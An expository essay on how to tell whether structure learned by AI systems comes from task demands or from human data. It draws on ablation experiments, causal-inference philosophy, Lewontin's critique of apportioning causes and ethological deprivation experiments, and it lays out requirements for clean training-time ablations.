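# Task or human inheritance: finding the cause of what an AI system learns

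## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence systems that learn, rather than follow rules written by a programmer, often develop structure that nobody designed. A chess program may come to track threats to the king, and a language model may learn to check its work. The system may have needed such a structure to do well at its task, or it may have copied it from material that people made, above all human writing. The origin matters because a structure that the task required may also appear in anything else that faces the same task, including animals and people, whereas a copied structure is mostly evidence about the text it came from.

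Two systems that seem to refer to themselves show the difficulty. One is an ordinary chatbot, which writes "I" in almost every conversation. The other is a pair of small agents that Wu and Xiao (2026) trained on a coordination game in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*. Each agent has a state, one of three values, that its partner cannot see, and the pair does well only if each agent acts correctly on both states. At every step, an agent can send one of seven tokens. One token stands for silence, and the other six have no meaning at first. After training, the tokens an agent sends carry information about its own state.

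A chatbot's use of "I" is easy to explain. Its language model learned by predicting the next word of an enormous quantity of human writing, in which people call themselves "I", so it would use the pronoun in the right places even if it had learned only the habits of that text. It may also have an internal record of itself that "I" refers to, but its use of the word can't show whether it does. Wu and Xiao's agents had no text to copy and no word for "I" in their vocabulary. They also didn't inherit a shared dictionary, since no two of the ten training runs settled on the same meanings for the tokens. But they had to tell each other about themselves to win their game. Doing so is self-reference in a thin sense, and Wu and Xiao suspend judgment on whether any experience goes with it.

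### Networks and how they learn

Both systems are neural networks, programs that pass numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit combines the values it receives and outputs a result. The *weights* are the numbers that set how strongly one unit influences another. During training, a rule called the *optimiser* adjusts the weights many thousands of times, each time in a direction that should improve the output. The weights are fixed once training ends, but the network's *activity*, the values its units compute while processing an input, changes with every input.

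*Pretraining* is a long first round of training on a large, general dataset, before any training for a particular use. For a language model, the data is text. In *reinforcement learning*, the system acts and receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome, and training makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. Reinforcement learning can start from random weights or from a pretrained language model. People call both kinds of system agents, which makes them easy to confuse. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) calls an agent that never trained on text a trial-and-error learner, and distinguishes it from a language model equipped with tools such as web search.

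An *internal representation* is a pattern in the network's activity that varies regularly with some feature of the input or of the system, such as the number of dots in a picture. Researchers look for one by training a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the feature from the activity. A successful probe shows that the information is available, but not that the network uses it.

Training also involves chance, starting with the initial weights. A *seed* is the number that fixes the random draws in one run, so training with ten seeds repeats the same experiment ten times. If a structure appears in only two of those runs, it is very unlikely that the task requires it.

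*Task demand* is what a system must do to score well on its training objective in its environment. An *inherited human prior* is structure that a system takes from human-made data and did not have to work out for its task (in statistics, a "prior" is what one assumes before seeing the evidence). The two nearly coincide in pretraining on text, because the objective is to predict what people wrote and a good way to do that is to absorb how people write. The distinction becomes useful when there is a further task, such as winning at Go or coordinating with a partner, that a system could in principle learn without any text.

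*Training from scratch* starts from random weights, with no earlier training on other data. In what Wu and Xiao call a *prior-minimal design*, the environment, the reward and the architecture also contain as little human knowledge as possible. They say the amount is minimal, not zero, and concede in a footnote that their own knowledge went into the design of all three.

### Five routes for human knowledge

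Human knowledge can enter through the training data, the architecture, the initialisation and optimiser, the environment with its reward and curriculum, and the researcher's choice of what to measure and report. Training from scratch closes only the route through the data, and only if the new training data contains nothing people made. For example, an image classifier that starts from random weights and learns from labelled photographs counts as trained from scratch, even though people made both the photographs and the labels.

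The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered a formula that makes the limits of the method easy to see. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, writes

cognition = f(a, r, k, e),

where a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in formats of representation, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. A true blank slate would have r and k at zero and a close to it. Marcus cites two older results to show that no system gets there. David Wolpert's No Free Lunch theorem of 1996 implies that a cannot be zero, because every learning algorithm generalises in some particular way and none is best for all problems. Stuart Geman and colleagues had argued in 1992 that r cannot be zero either. Taking away human games or human text changes e and leaves the other three terms where they were.

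A case outside self-reference shows most clearly what the data route can do. Researchers gave GPT-4 a standard anxiety questionnaire after a narrative of a traumatic event, and it scored in the range that indicates high anxiety in people. When a relaxation text followed the narrative, the score fell. Human writing is full of descriptions of how people respond to trauma and to relaxation. Schulz and Scheuber asked three language models from other developers what a person would score after reading the same texts, and all three predicted the direction and size of both the rise and the fall. A system with an anxiety-like state would give the same answers as one extrapolating from human writing, so the experiment cannot show whether GPT-4 had such a state. Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 published studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or induce comparable states in them, and found none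 that had ruled out extrapolation from the training text. They contrast the language model with a rat that has received inescapable shocks and later fails to escape shocks it could avoid. The rat has read nothing about helplessness, and neither has an agent that learned from scratch without text.

A system that learns from no human data can still inherit human choices through its architecture. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind presented in 2017 as having started *tabula rasa*, learned from no human games. But its network contained convolutional layers, which apply the same pattern detector at every point of the board, so that a shape learned in one corner counts as the same shape elsewhere. This is roughly true of Go, and the program did not have to learn it. Marcus offers no experiment, but says he would be astonished if a version without convolution or something similar played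 as well after a comparable amount of training. The layers were a human choice whether or not he is right.

Random starting weights can support an ability that might seem to come from training. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared AlexNet, a well-known image network, before and after training on photographs. A simple classifier read the activity of one layer and had to pick which of two pictures held more dots. It was right 84.5% of the time with the untrained network and 85.4% with the trained one, where guessing gives 50%. Someone who tested only the trained network might have credited the photographs with an ability that was almost wholly there beforehand. Training helped more on a harder test, in which the classifier had to pick the picture with the larger share of white dots. When that picture had fewer white dots in total, the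 classifier was right 49.9% of the time with the untrained network and 60.6% with the trained one.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the early ability comes from the architecture and how much from the distribution used to set the starting weights. Researchers also choose that distribution. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) drew the weights of some untrained networks evenly from between −0.1 and 0.1, and those of others from a bell curve centred on zero. The optimiser that then adjusts the weights isn't neutral either, if Marcus is right about what the No Free Lunch theorem implies.

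Wu and Xiao's set-up shows how much an environment can supply. To study whether an agent detects that its message went wrong, they gave it an echo, an input line that returns the agent's last message and sometimes garbles it. They reduced the reward slightly for every message, because agents that already spoke at every step could not have spoken more after a garbled echo. They introduced the difficulties one after another in a four-phase curriculum. These decisions are sensible, and Wu and Xiao made them knowing which behaviour they were looking for. They also ran controls to find out how much of the behaviour the echo line itself explains. The human contribution can be more obvious in game programs. AlphaGo Zero's training exploited the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board does not change the game. DeepMind left this technique out for chess, where rotation does change the game.

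A choice of measurement can add human concepts to the description of a network without adding them to the network itself, and this damages a claim about origins just as much as adding them to the network would. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model, after setting all its weights at random. A probe on this network's activity sorted 300 sentences from film reviews into favourable and unfavourable with nontrivial accuracy, probably because even a random network preserves some information about the input words, from which the probe can learn to tell the two kinds apart. The paper's basic remedy is to run the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and see how much of the finding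 remains.

A similar problem arises in research on number sense. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* reports that when the statistical test uses too few images, units in untrained networks seem tuned to particular numbers, with response curves like those of monkey neurons. It attributes this tuning to flawed analysis. The objection applies more to Cho and colleagues' count of number-tuned units (7.7% of units before training, 5.7% after) than to the accuracy of their classifier.

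Finding the cause of what a system learns depends as much on what researchers report as on what they measure. Marcus suspected that DeepMind had tried its earlier Atari-playing system, which had much less built in, on Go and had not published the failure. His only evidence was that the test would have been easy to run. Even if he was wrong, selective reporting can hide a human contribution. If a team tries twenty set-ups and publishes only the one in which a structure emerged, human selection partly caused a result that the publication attributes to the task.

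### Ablation, before and after training

To tell these sources apart, researchers use ablation, which means removing something and seeing what changes. A *train-time ablation* trains a new system without one ingredient and compares it with a matched system that had it. A *test-time ablation* disables a part or an input of an already trained system and measures the effect. Wu and Xiao did both with the echo line. Agents that trained with the line permanently silent never formed the response to garbled messages, so the echo helped produce the response. Agents that trained with the echo and then lost it stopped responding, so they still depended on it after training.

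*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a definition that fits the test-time sense of ablation. It treats a network as a set of variables, each with a mechanism that computes its value from the values of others. A *hard intervention* replaces the mechanisms of some variables with constants and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, silencing a unit means fixing its value at zero and letting the rest of the network compute as usual. No hard intervention on the finished network is equivalent to a train-time ablation, because the ingredient left out of training could have influenced every weight.

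The word "ablation" came from surgery, where it means the removal of tissue. Experimenters on animals used it for operations that removed part of a brain to find out what that part did. The results could be hard to interpret. Karl Lashley, an American psychologist, studied how rats with damaged brains learned mazes, and W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* describes how some of his successors interpreted such work. A rat in a maze has to connect many stimuli of touch, smell, hearing and sight with its movements. If those connections lie in many parts of the brain, a small injury destroys only a few of them and impairs the rat's learning slightly, while a larger injury impairs it more. A small impairment is therefore weak evidence that the damaged part had no role.

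In AI, the term "ablation" goes back to work on speech. Methodological writing of the 1980s credited it to a 1975 tutorial on speech understanding systems by Allen Newell, a founder of the field. Newell was a major adviser to the speech-recognition programme of ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, according to National Academies Press' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997). Speech programs of the period, such as Hearsay-II, combined many separate sources of knowledge, which made it natural to ask what each one contributed. By 1988, advice on method recommended ablation to AI researchers in general, but cautioned that it is informative only if the program can still solve problems without the missing part. Many programs could not, and for those the advice was to replace a sophisticated component with a simple one, for example by using exhaustive search instead of a clever strategy.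 Cognitive modellers also damaged artificial neural networks to imitate brain injury, and discussed how far the analogy held.

People had written the speech programs by hand, so there was no training run to repeat with an ingredient missing, and only the test-time sense of the word applied. The train-time sense requires a system that learned its behavior. Its closest parallel in biology is probably raising an animal in the dark, rather than surgery. Researchers do this to find out what early experience of light contributes to the animal's vision.

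## What causal claim a training experiment can support

A train-time ablation relies on what John Stuart Mill called the "method of difference" in *A System of Logic* (1843). Mill argued that if two cases differ in only one circumstance, and a phenomenon occurs only in the case where that circumstance is present, then the circumstance is the cause of the phenomenon or an indispensable part of the cause. Wu and Xiao's agents responded to garbled messages only if they had trained with a working echo line, so by Mill's rule the echo is part of the cause. It is not the whole cause, because an echo line attached to a network that never trains would not produce the response.

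No two real cases agree in every circumstance but one. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward placed the requirement on the experimenter's action instead of on the cases. On his account, X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y. A manipulation counts as an intervention only if it overrides whatever normally determines X and fixes its value, affects Y only through X, and is uncorrelated with other causes of Y.

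Suppose a team wants to know whether human text caused a structure found in a game-playing agent. The team compares an agent built on a pretrained language model with one that starts from random weights, and finds the structure only in the pretrained agent. Starting from random weights removes the text, but it also removes a long period of training, which may make weights easier to adjust regardless of the data. Either difference could explain the result, so the comparison can't show that the text caused the structure. If the team also spent more time tuning the pretrained agent, that tuning is another possible cause, separate from pretraining. Controls can address many of these problems.

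Even a perfect intervention can show only that a task demand affects what a system learns under some conditions. Geiger and colleagues, citing Woodward, define Y as causally dependent on X if there is at least one way of fixing all the other variables such that changing X changes Y. Applied to training, this means that a structure depends on a task demand if the demand makes a difference for at least one combination of data, architecture and everything else. The demand may make no difference in any other combination. An experiment that finds an effect has found one such combination, and the size of the effect is specific to it.

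### The effect of a demand, with and without the prior

The same set-up can produce a structure with one seed and not with another, so an effect of training is a difference between averages over many runs. Let T be 1 if the task demands the structure. Let T be 0 if the system trains on a matched task that it can solve without the structure, such as a version of Wu and Xiao's game in which each agent sees its partner's state. Let P be 1 if the system has an inherited human prior and 0 if it has none. Write p(T, P) for the expected share of runs in which the structure appears when the experimenter sets T and P to those values. The effect of the demand is then

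p(1, 0) − p(0, 0) without the prior, and

p(1, 1) − p(0, 1) with it.

Nothing forces these two differences to be equal. In the following example, all the numbers are invented.

| Share of runs with the structure | No human prior | Human prior |
|---|---|---|
| No task demand | 5% | 55% |
| Task demand | 60% | 65% |

The demand adds 55 percentage points when there is no prior and 10 when there is one. The prior adds 50 points without the demand and 5 with it. Together they raise the frequency by 60 points, from 5% to 65%. How much of that rise is due to the task depends on which factor is counted first, and either order is correct. The demand's share is 55 of the 60 points (92%) if it is counted first, and 10 of the 60 (17%) if the prior is counted first.

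One remedy is to average each factor's contribution over the two orders. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value, and here it is 32.5 points for the demand and 27.5 for the prior. The average is well defined, but no experiment in the example produces it, because adding or removing the demand changes the frequency by either 55 points or 10.

The 100% ceiling on percentages does not alone explain why the effects of the two causes don't add up here. Adding them would give 5 + 55 + 50 = 110%, which is impossible. But the effects also don't add up in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures), which have no ceiling. On that scale, the demand adds 3.35 without the prior and only 0.42 with it.

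Even with neither cause present, 5% of runs produce the structure, so ten such runs have a 40% chance of producing it at least once. A team that reported one success in ten runs from scratch would therefore have very little evidence that the task contributed to the structure.

Causes can also fail separately and work together. The numbers in this table are invented too.

| Share of runs with the structure | No human prior | Human prior |
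|---|---|---|
| No task demand | 5% | 5% |
| Task demand | 5% | 70% |

This could happen if a network with random weights never produced a rewarded answer, so there was nothing for the demand to reinforce, while a network trained only on human text didn't need the structure and so didn't form it. A researcher who trained only from scratch would find that the demand has no effect. One who started with both causes and removed either the demand or the prior would find an effect of 65 points. Adding the effects of those two removals gives 130 points, twice the actual rise of 65. In the earlier example, the same procedure accounts for only 15 points of a 60-point rise.

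### Why interacting causes have no shares

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), the biologist Richard Lewontin makes the general argument about genes and environments. He separates two questions that people often confuse. The first is which of two alternative causes was at work, for example whether a disorder comes from one rare gene or from many ordinary ones. The second is how much each of several causes contributed to a result they produced jointly. If two men lay bricks, we can measure their contributions to the wall by counting each man's bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick doesn't show who contributed more.

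Task and human inheritance are occasionally alternatives. Wu and Xiao's agents, for example, had no human text, so their signals can't have come from it. But when a pretrained language model is trained further on a task, both stages adjust the same weights, and a structure can't be divided into a percentage from each. The psychologist Kurt Koffka made the same point in the 1920s with an electric current, as Senchuk (1986) recalls in *How Not to Identify Innate Behaviors*. The strength of the current is proportional to both the electromotive force and the conductivity of the circuit, so it makes no sense to ask how much of it is due to either.

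Many sciences get round the problem by changing the question. They ask how much of the variation in a population goes with variation in each cause, and answer with the analysis of variance. In Lewontin's notation,

Y − μ = (G − μ) + (E − μ) + GE + e,

where Y is one individual's height, say, and μ is the population mean. G is the average for everyone with the same genes, E is the average for everyone in the same environment, GE is the interaction that the two averages leave over, and e is the remaining error. The equation seems to separate the causes. Lewontin objected that its terms depend on which genes and environments happen to be common, so that the result describes one population at one time.

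In the invented example with separate effects, the average effect of the demand depends heavily on how many of the surveyed systems have a human prior. Suppose that nine in ten have the prior, and that the demand is equally common among systems with and without it. The average effect of the demand is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 55, or 14.5 points. If only one system in ten has the prior, the average effect is 50.5 points. The demand would look minor in the first survey and dominant in the second, although it works the same way in both. Lewontin also pointed out that holding the environment constant can increase the total variation, because the genotypes may differ most in the environment that the experimenter picks. "Variation due to X" is therefore not the variation that would disappear if X stopped varying.

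Lewontin wanted biologists to study the norm of reaction, a table that gives the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. The analysis of variance recovers the causal relations if the effects of genotype and environment are additive, but he thought this was rare. He plotted older data on how well fruit-fly larvae with different chromosomes survived at three temperatures. Many of the lines crossed, so the better chromosome at one temperature was the worse one at another. Nobody can measure a norm of reaction for complex human traits, because nobody can raise the same genotype in several environments. But researchers who train networks can put the same architecture through all four conditions, and their main obstacle is the cost of the runs.

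Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, complains that Lewontin's own examples blur the difference between an effect and the measurable factor behind it. The invented tables have the same problem, even when complete. "Human prior" labels a whole body of data, and a rise from 5% to 55% doesn't identify what in the data was responsible.

Lewontin's argument makes it meaningless to assign percentage shares to causes in a single case, but it does not rule out every question about origin. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, agrees that crediting genes or environment for one individual's trait makes no sense, but allows that one of them may be responsible for more of the variation in a population. Like Lewontin, he thinks the analysis of variance is the wrong tool for measuring this. The Brains Blog's *Nativism Meets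 the Causal Revolution*, which draws on joint work with Northcott, also defends the distinction between innate and acquired traits. Suppose A is taller than B, who had the same diet and different genes, and also taller than C, who had similar genes and a different diet. The difference from B is innate and the difference from C is acquired. "Is A's height innate?" can be answered only once someone names the comparison, and the answer then also indicates where to intervene to change the trait.

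This seems right for training experiments too. "In systems without human data, the demand raised the frequency from 5% to 60%" is a finding that other researchers can check, while "The task explains 92% of the structure" is not a finding.

### Can produce, can do without, did produce

A claim that the task *can* produce a structure is a claim of sufficiency. It means that, given the architecture and the rest of the set-up, adding the task's demand is enough to produce the structure, at least in a good share of runs. A claim that the structure *needs no* human data is about necessity, and means that the structure can arise without such data. A claim that the task *did* produce the structure in a particular pretrained model is about what philosophers call actual cause, meaning what caused the structure in that model's own history rather than what tends to cause it.

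If a structure appears in a system trained from scratch without human data, this supports the claims that a system "can" develop the structure and "needs no" human data to do so. In principle, one such system is enough. Crediting the task also requires a comparison, since an ability may exist before training, as it did in Cho and colleagues' image network. In the invented example, the comparison is between 60% and 5%, which clearly favours the task. The conclusion applies only to human data, not to the other routes by which human knowledge can enter a system.

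Neither result shows that the task produced the structure in a pretrained model, because that model had another possible source for it. The two sources may also have *overdetermined* the outcome, meaning that either would have been enough on its own. For example, if two sparks land in dry hay at the same moment, either one alone would have set it on fire.

The invented numbers imply a great deal of overdetermination. Suppose each of 100 seeds is run under all four conditions, and adding a cause never prevents the structure. The structure appears with 60 seeds under the demand alone and with 55 under the prior alone. All of those seeds must be among the 65 that succeed when both causes are present, so the two groups share at least 60 + 55 − 65 = 50 seeds. Five of these would have shown the structure with neither cause. That leaves at least 45 of the 65 successful runs in which either cause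 alone would have produced the structure.

Under the common "but-for" test, something is a cause if the effect would not have occurred without it. In those 45 runs, removing either the demand or the prior leaves the structure in place, so neither counts as a cause, even though removing both makes the structure disappear. Many philosophers respond by counting something as a cause if it makes a difference once its backup is removed. On that view, the demand and the prior both caused the structure, which is sensible but doesn't help us choose between them.

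The same table gives the chance that a system with the structure would have lacked it without the demand, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls the probability of necessity. It is 55 in 60, or 92%, among systems trained from scratch, and 10 in 65, or 15%, among systems with the prior. Applying the 92% to systems with the prior would be a large error, even though both experiments were sound. The calculation assumes that adding a cause never prevents the structure. Real pretraining might violate this assumption, for instance by entrenching habits that interfere with the structure.

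Evidence about what caused a structure in a particular model has to come from that model's training history. If a copy saved before task training already has the structure, the human data produced it, even if the task would have produced it later. If the structure appears only during task training, the demands of the task probably contributed, but they may have been effective only because the model had already learned from human data, as in the example where only the combination succeeds.

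Failure to learn a structure from scratch is harder to interpret than success. Human data is necessary only if no set-up without it can produce the structure, and a failed experiment has tested only one set-up. A larger network, longer training or a task that got harder more gradually might have succeeded. The failure may also be due to chance, since a set-up that produces the structure in 10% of runs will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. Many varied failures are some evidence that the data is needed in practice, but a single success from scratch would refute the claim that it is necessary.

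### The deprivation experiment and its critics

Biologists argued over an experiment of the same form in the mid-twentieth century. Konrad Lorenz, a zoologist who helped found the biological study of animal behaviour, wanted to know which behaviour an animal owes to evolution and which to its own experience. In *Evolution and Modification of Behavior*, Lorenz (1965) recommends rearing an animal as normally as possible while withholding one piece of information. For example, a male stickleback, a small fish, has a red belly and fights rival males. If a male that has never seen a rival attacks an object that is red underneath, its information about what a rival looks like is innate, according to Lorenz.

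The American psychologist Daniel Lehrman had attacked this way of thinking in 1953. He argued that an animal reared in isolation is isolated only from particular things. It still has a body, a temperature and some kind of surroundings, and any of these may contribute to behaviour that looks unlearned. One hypothesis at issue was that a chick embryo's heartbeat moves its head, and that this movement helps the bird learn to peck. If so, a chick that hatched alone in the dark would still have had that experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* explains that Lehrman thought internal and external influences interact in many ways during development, and that no single pattern marks out the behaviour that evolved. His teacher T. C. Schneirla, quoted by the psychologist Gregory Kohn, went so far as to say that the problem was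 how behaviour develops, rather than how to sort the innate from the acquired.

An experiment that Lorenz himself describes shows how easily an experimenter can miss a source of practice. The ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt reared rats with no solid objects to handle, to see whether they could build nests without experience. He noticed that rats used their own tails in place of nesting material, so he removed their tails too.

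Lorenz had a good reply to the general objection. He agreed that a stickleback needs oxygen, food, light and countless other things to develop, and that it would never fight without them. But none of them can carry the information that a rival is red underneath. The experimenter therefore has to control only the factors that could carry the information in question, not everything that affects development. The same applies to trained networks. The size of the optimiser's steps may determine whether a network learns anything, but it can't carry the information that English speakers call themselves "I".

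Lorenz's reply works best for arbitrary details. Hardly anything in a fish tank correlates with the colour of a rival's belly, and hardly anything outside English text correlates with the English pronoun. The reply is weaker for structure that is useful in many situations, such as a sense of number or a record of one's own state, because a system could learn it from many kinds of experience. A network trained without human text could still learn number if its world contains countable things. That would support the claim that the structure needs no human data, which is the point of the experiment, but it wouldn't show that the structure was there from the start.

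The reply also assumes that the experimenter knows every route by which the information could arrive. Senchuk invented a case in which this assumption fails. Suppose that red spots form on the inside of an eggshell only when the outside temperature is within a certain range, that the embryo learns to peck at the spots, and that the hatched chick therefore pecks at red seeds. An experimenter who keeps seeds away from the chick until the test will wrongly call the pecking innate, because the chick learned it from spots that have nothing to do with seeds but work just as well. If red seeds also depend on the temperature, the spots even carry information about the world outside the egg. Senchuk admits that the example is far-fetched, but his argument requires only that it be possible, and human-made data can give a network information in many more indirect ways.

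In a passage that Senchuk quotes, Lorenz wrote that if the deprived stickleback does not fight, it doesn't follow that the response normally depends on learning. The experimenter may have withheld "building stones" that the animal needed to develop at all, or the test may lack something that triggers the response. The same two explanations apply when a network trained from scratch doesn't show the structure. Pretraining may supply general competence that any structure would need, without supplying the structure itself, or the network trained from scratch may have the structure but the test doesn't bring it out.

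Lorenz came to think that Lehrman's criticism had exposed one fault in his own school. He had mocked the heartbeat hypothesis for requiring an "innate schoolmarm", a built-in teacher that knows in advance which movements the bird will need. He then realised that any learning that reliably improves behaviour needs such a teacher, and that the older ethologists had never asked where it came from. The parallel question for a network is who chose the learning rule and the reward. But Lorenz still distinguished the innate from the learned. He rejected the view that all behaviour is a blend of the two, and insisted on tracing each fit between an animal and its environment to one source or the other.

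His cases suggest that this is often possible if the piece of behaviour is small enough. Eibl-Eibesfeldt's rats made complete nest-building movements as soon as they had material, and slow-motion film showed no difference between their movements and those of experienced rats. But they often made the heaping movements in the air, an inch or so above a few flat strips of paper, and had to learn when each movement was useful. Greylag geese recognise the posture that invites mating without having learned it, but they have to learn what a member of their own species looks like. These two pieces can be separated, though neither works alone. Hand-reared geese tried to mount human swimmers, who lie low and long in the water, but ignored other floating objects of the same shape.

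## What makes an ablation clean

A *clean ablation* removes the suspected cause and changes nothing else, so researchers can attribute any difference in outcome to that cause. Lorenz could do this by rearing a stickleback that had never seen a rival and leaving the rest of its tank as it was. It is harder in AI training, because taking one ingredient out of a training run usually disturbs other things.

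AI researchers run most ablations to find out which parts of a new method improve its score. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) collected 230 ablations from 83 papers, of which 41% removed a component and 59% modified one. Ablations are now routine. At least one reviewer mentioned them for nearly half of the papers submitted between 2023 and 2025 to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference.

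An engineer who wants a better score can accept some doubt about why removing an ingredient lowered the score, but a claim about where a structure came from allows less doubt. Testing such a claim involves comparing two groups of runs, called the *arms* of the experiment, one with the ingredient and one without. The causal account leads to nine requirements for this comparison.

| Requirement | Error it prevents |
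|---|---|
| One difference between the arms | Crediting the ingredient with the effect of something else that changed |
| Equal data quantity and compute | Mistaking the effect of less training for the effect of the missing ingredient |
| Settings retuned for each arm | Handicapping the arm for which nobody chose the settings |
| Equal competence on the main task | Mistaking general weakness for the absence of the structure |
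| A sham ablation | Crediting the ingredient with what any removal of that size would do |
| Restoring the ingredient | Mistaking accidental damage to the ablated arm for an effect of the removal |
| Graded doses | Resting the claim on a single contrast that some other flaw could produce |
| An audit for leakage | Concluding that a structure needs no human data when the data came in by another route |
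| A decision rule fixed before the results | Picking the analysis that gives the answer the team hoped for |

Some of these requirements conflict with each other, and few experiments could meet all nine in full.

### Deleting a tenth of a corpus

Suppose a language model checks its work when it solves puzzles, and a team suspects that the habit comes from mathematical writing. The training corpus contains 100 billion tokens (words and word fragments), including 10 billion of mathematics, 10 billion of law and 18 billion of computer code. The team deletes the mathematics and trains a new model on the rest, and the new model does not check its work.

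The new model was trained without mathematics, but it was also trained on a tenth less text and, if each text is used once, for a tenth fewer steps. A style of writing has become rarer too, because few other texts set out a problem, solve it in numbered steps and then verify the answer. Every other subject now makes up a larger share of the corpus, with code, for example, going from 18% to 20%. Any of these changes might have removed the habit even if mathematics as a subject had nothing to do with it.

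Three more corpora help to separate the explanations.

| Corpus | Tokens | Share of mathematics | Share of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100 billion | 10% | 18% |
| Mathematics deleted | 90 billion | 0% | 20% |
| Random tenth deleted | 90 billion | 10% | 18% |
| Law deleted | 90 billion | 11% | 20% |
| Mathematics replaced by chemistry problems | 100 billion | close to 0% | 18% |

Deleting a random tenth is a *sham ablation*, a control that removes something irrelevant of the same size to show what removal as such does. The name comes from animal experiments in which a control group goes through surgery but loses no tissue. The random deletion costs the model as much text and as many training steps as deleting the mathematics, but it leaves the proportions alone. If the habit survives it, the smaller corpus does not explain the loss. Deleting the law is also a sham ablation, and it raises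 the share of code to 20%, just as deleting the mathematics does. It therefore tests whether the shift in the mix is responsible. (When the ingredient is an input signal and not a body of text, the counterpart is a yoked control, which keeps the statistics of the signal but breaks its link to the current situation.)

Replacing the removed mathematics with chemistry problems tests whether the style of worked solutions is enough to produce the habit. The chemistry problems also come with worked solutions, and the rest of the data keeps its original size and share. If the habit disappears here too, the style was not enough to produce it. If the habit survives, the team can't attribute it to mathematics as a subject, because text written in the same style produced it just as well.

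This last comparison is flawed because chemistry problems contain calculations, so using them brings back a little mathematics. Text without calculations would avoid this, but it would no longer have the same style. The team's best option is probably to try several replacements with different flaws. If they all give the same result, no single flaw is likely to explain it.

The arms should be equally competent, because a model that has read no mathematics may also be bad at puzzles, and a model that cannot start a puzzle has no work to check. The team could train the weaker model for longer until it catches up, but then the arms would no longer have equal compute. It could also look only at puzzles that both models solve. But if checking helps a model solve puzzles, the model without the habit is weaker because it lacks the habit, and both remedies hide part of the effect that the team wants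 to measure. It is safer to compare competence on something that doesn't depend on checking, such as predicting ordinary text.

### Settings that suit one arm

The best settings for a training run depend on the data, so using identical settings in both arms can favour one of them, even though it seems fair and follows the rule of one difference. One such setting is the *learning rate*, which controls the size of the steps in which the optimiser adjusts the weights. If the team chose its learning rate using the full corpus, the full corpus has an advantage that has nothing to do with mathematics.

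AI companies train small models to decide which data to use for a large one, normally with the same training settings for every candidate dataset. Wang, Wu and Lyu (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that even minor changes to these settings can flip the conclusion about which data is better. They propose a simple remedy, which is to train the small models with a lower learning rate. With this change, the small models' relative performance across 23 data recipes correlated strongly with that of large, fully tuned models. They tested the remedy on performance, so it may not work as well for finding out whether some structure forms.

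Language modelling already had a well-known case of this error. In the 2010s, researchers reported a series of improvements from new architectures. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) ran the same automatic search for good settings on three designs: the LSTM, a network from 1997 that reads a text word by word; the newer recurrent highway network; and a design that an automated search had produced. They measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the next word.

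On a standard test, the highway network's published perplexity was 65.4, while plain LSTMs of similar size had scored between 69.0 and 78.4. After the new search, with 24 million weights each, the LSTM, the oldest design, did best at 58.3, followed by the searched design at 59.7 and the highway network at 62.2. Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their set-up favoured the LSTM, but they thought it more likely that the highway network's inventors had already tuned it thoroughly, which they call nearly unavoidable when people develop a new model. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) independently got a record score from a plain LSTM at about the same time.

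Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, use this episode as an example of a general failure to identify where gains come from. They describe papers that introduce several changes at once without testing each, which leads readers to think every change is necessary when perhaps only one produced the gains. They admit to some of the bad habits they criticise. They also write that ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method.

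The problem persists in research on optimisers. Inventors of new optimisers have claimed that theirs train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. Wen, Hall and Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned ten optimisers with equal care and found that the speedup shrank to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion weights.

Retuning takes a lot of computing. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), a similar comparison, trained 2,900 models and used about 30,000 GPU hours. Automation may reduce the labour, though perhaps not the computing. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) introduced a tool in which a language model reads the settings tried so far and their scores, then proposes the next ones. Its experiments scored settings by general prediction error, which is also a sensible choice for an ablation.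 If a team instead picked settings by whether the structure appears, it would be searching for the result it wanted rather than for good settings.

### The training run as the unit of evidence

A team that asks one model 10,000 questions still has data from only one training run. More questions measure that model more precisely, but they can't show whether repeating the same procedure would produce a similar model.

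Repeating a training run may well not produce the same abilities. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied language models of five sizes from the open Pythia family, with ten runs of each size. In one test, the model reads a sequence, then the same sequence without its last item, and has to supply that item. All ten runs with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million learned to do this. At smaller sizes, some runs never learned it, despite having the same architecture and training text as runs that did. When the ability appeared, it did so abruptly, and at very different points in training for different runs. Its appearance coincided with new patterns of attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a model draws on. Copying those patterns into a version of the model saved just before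 the change recovered most of the ability.

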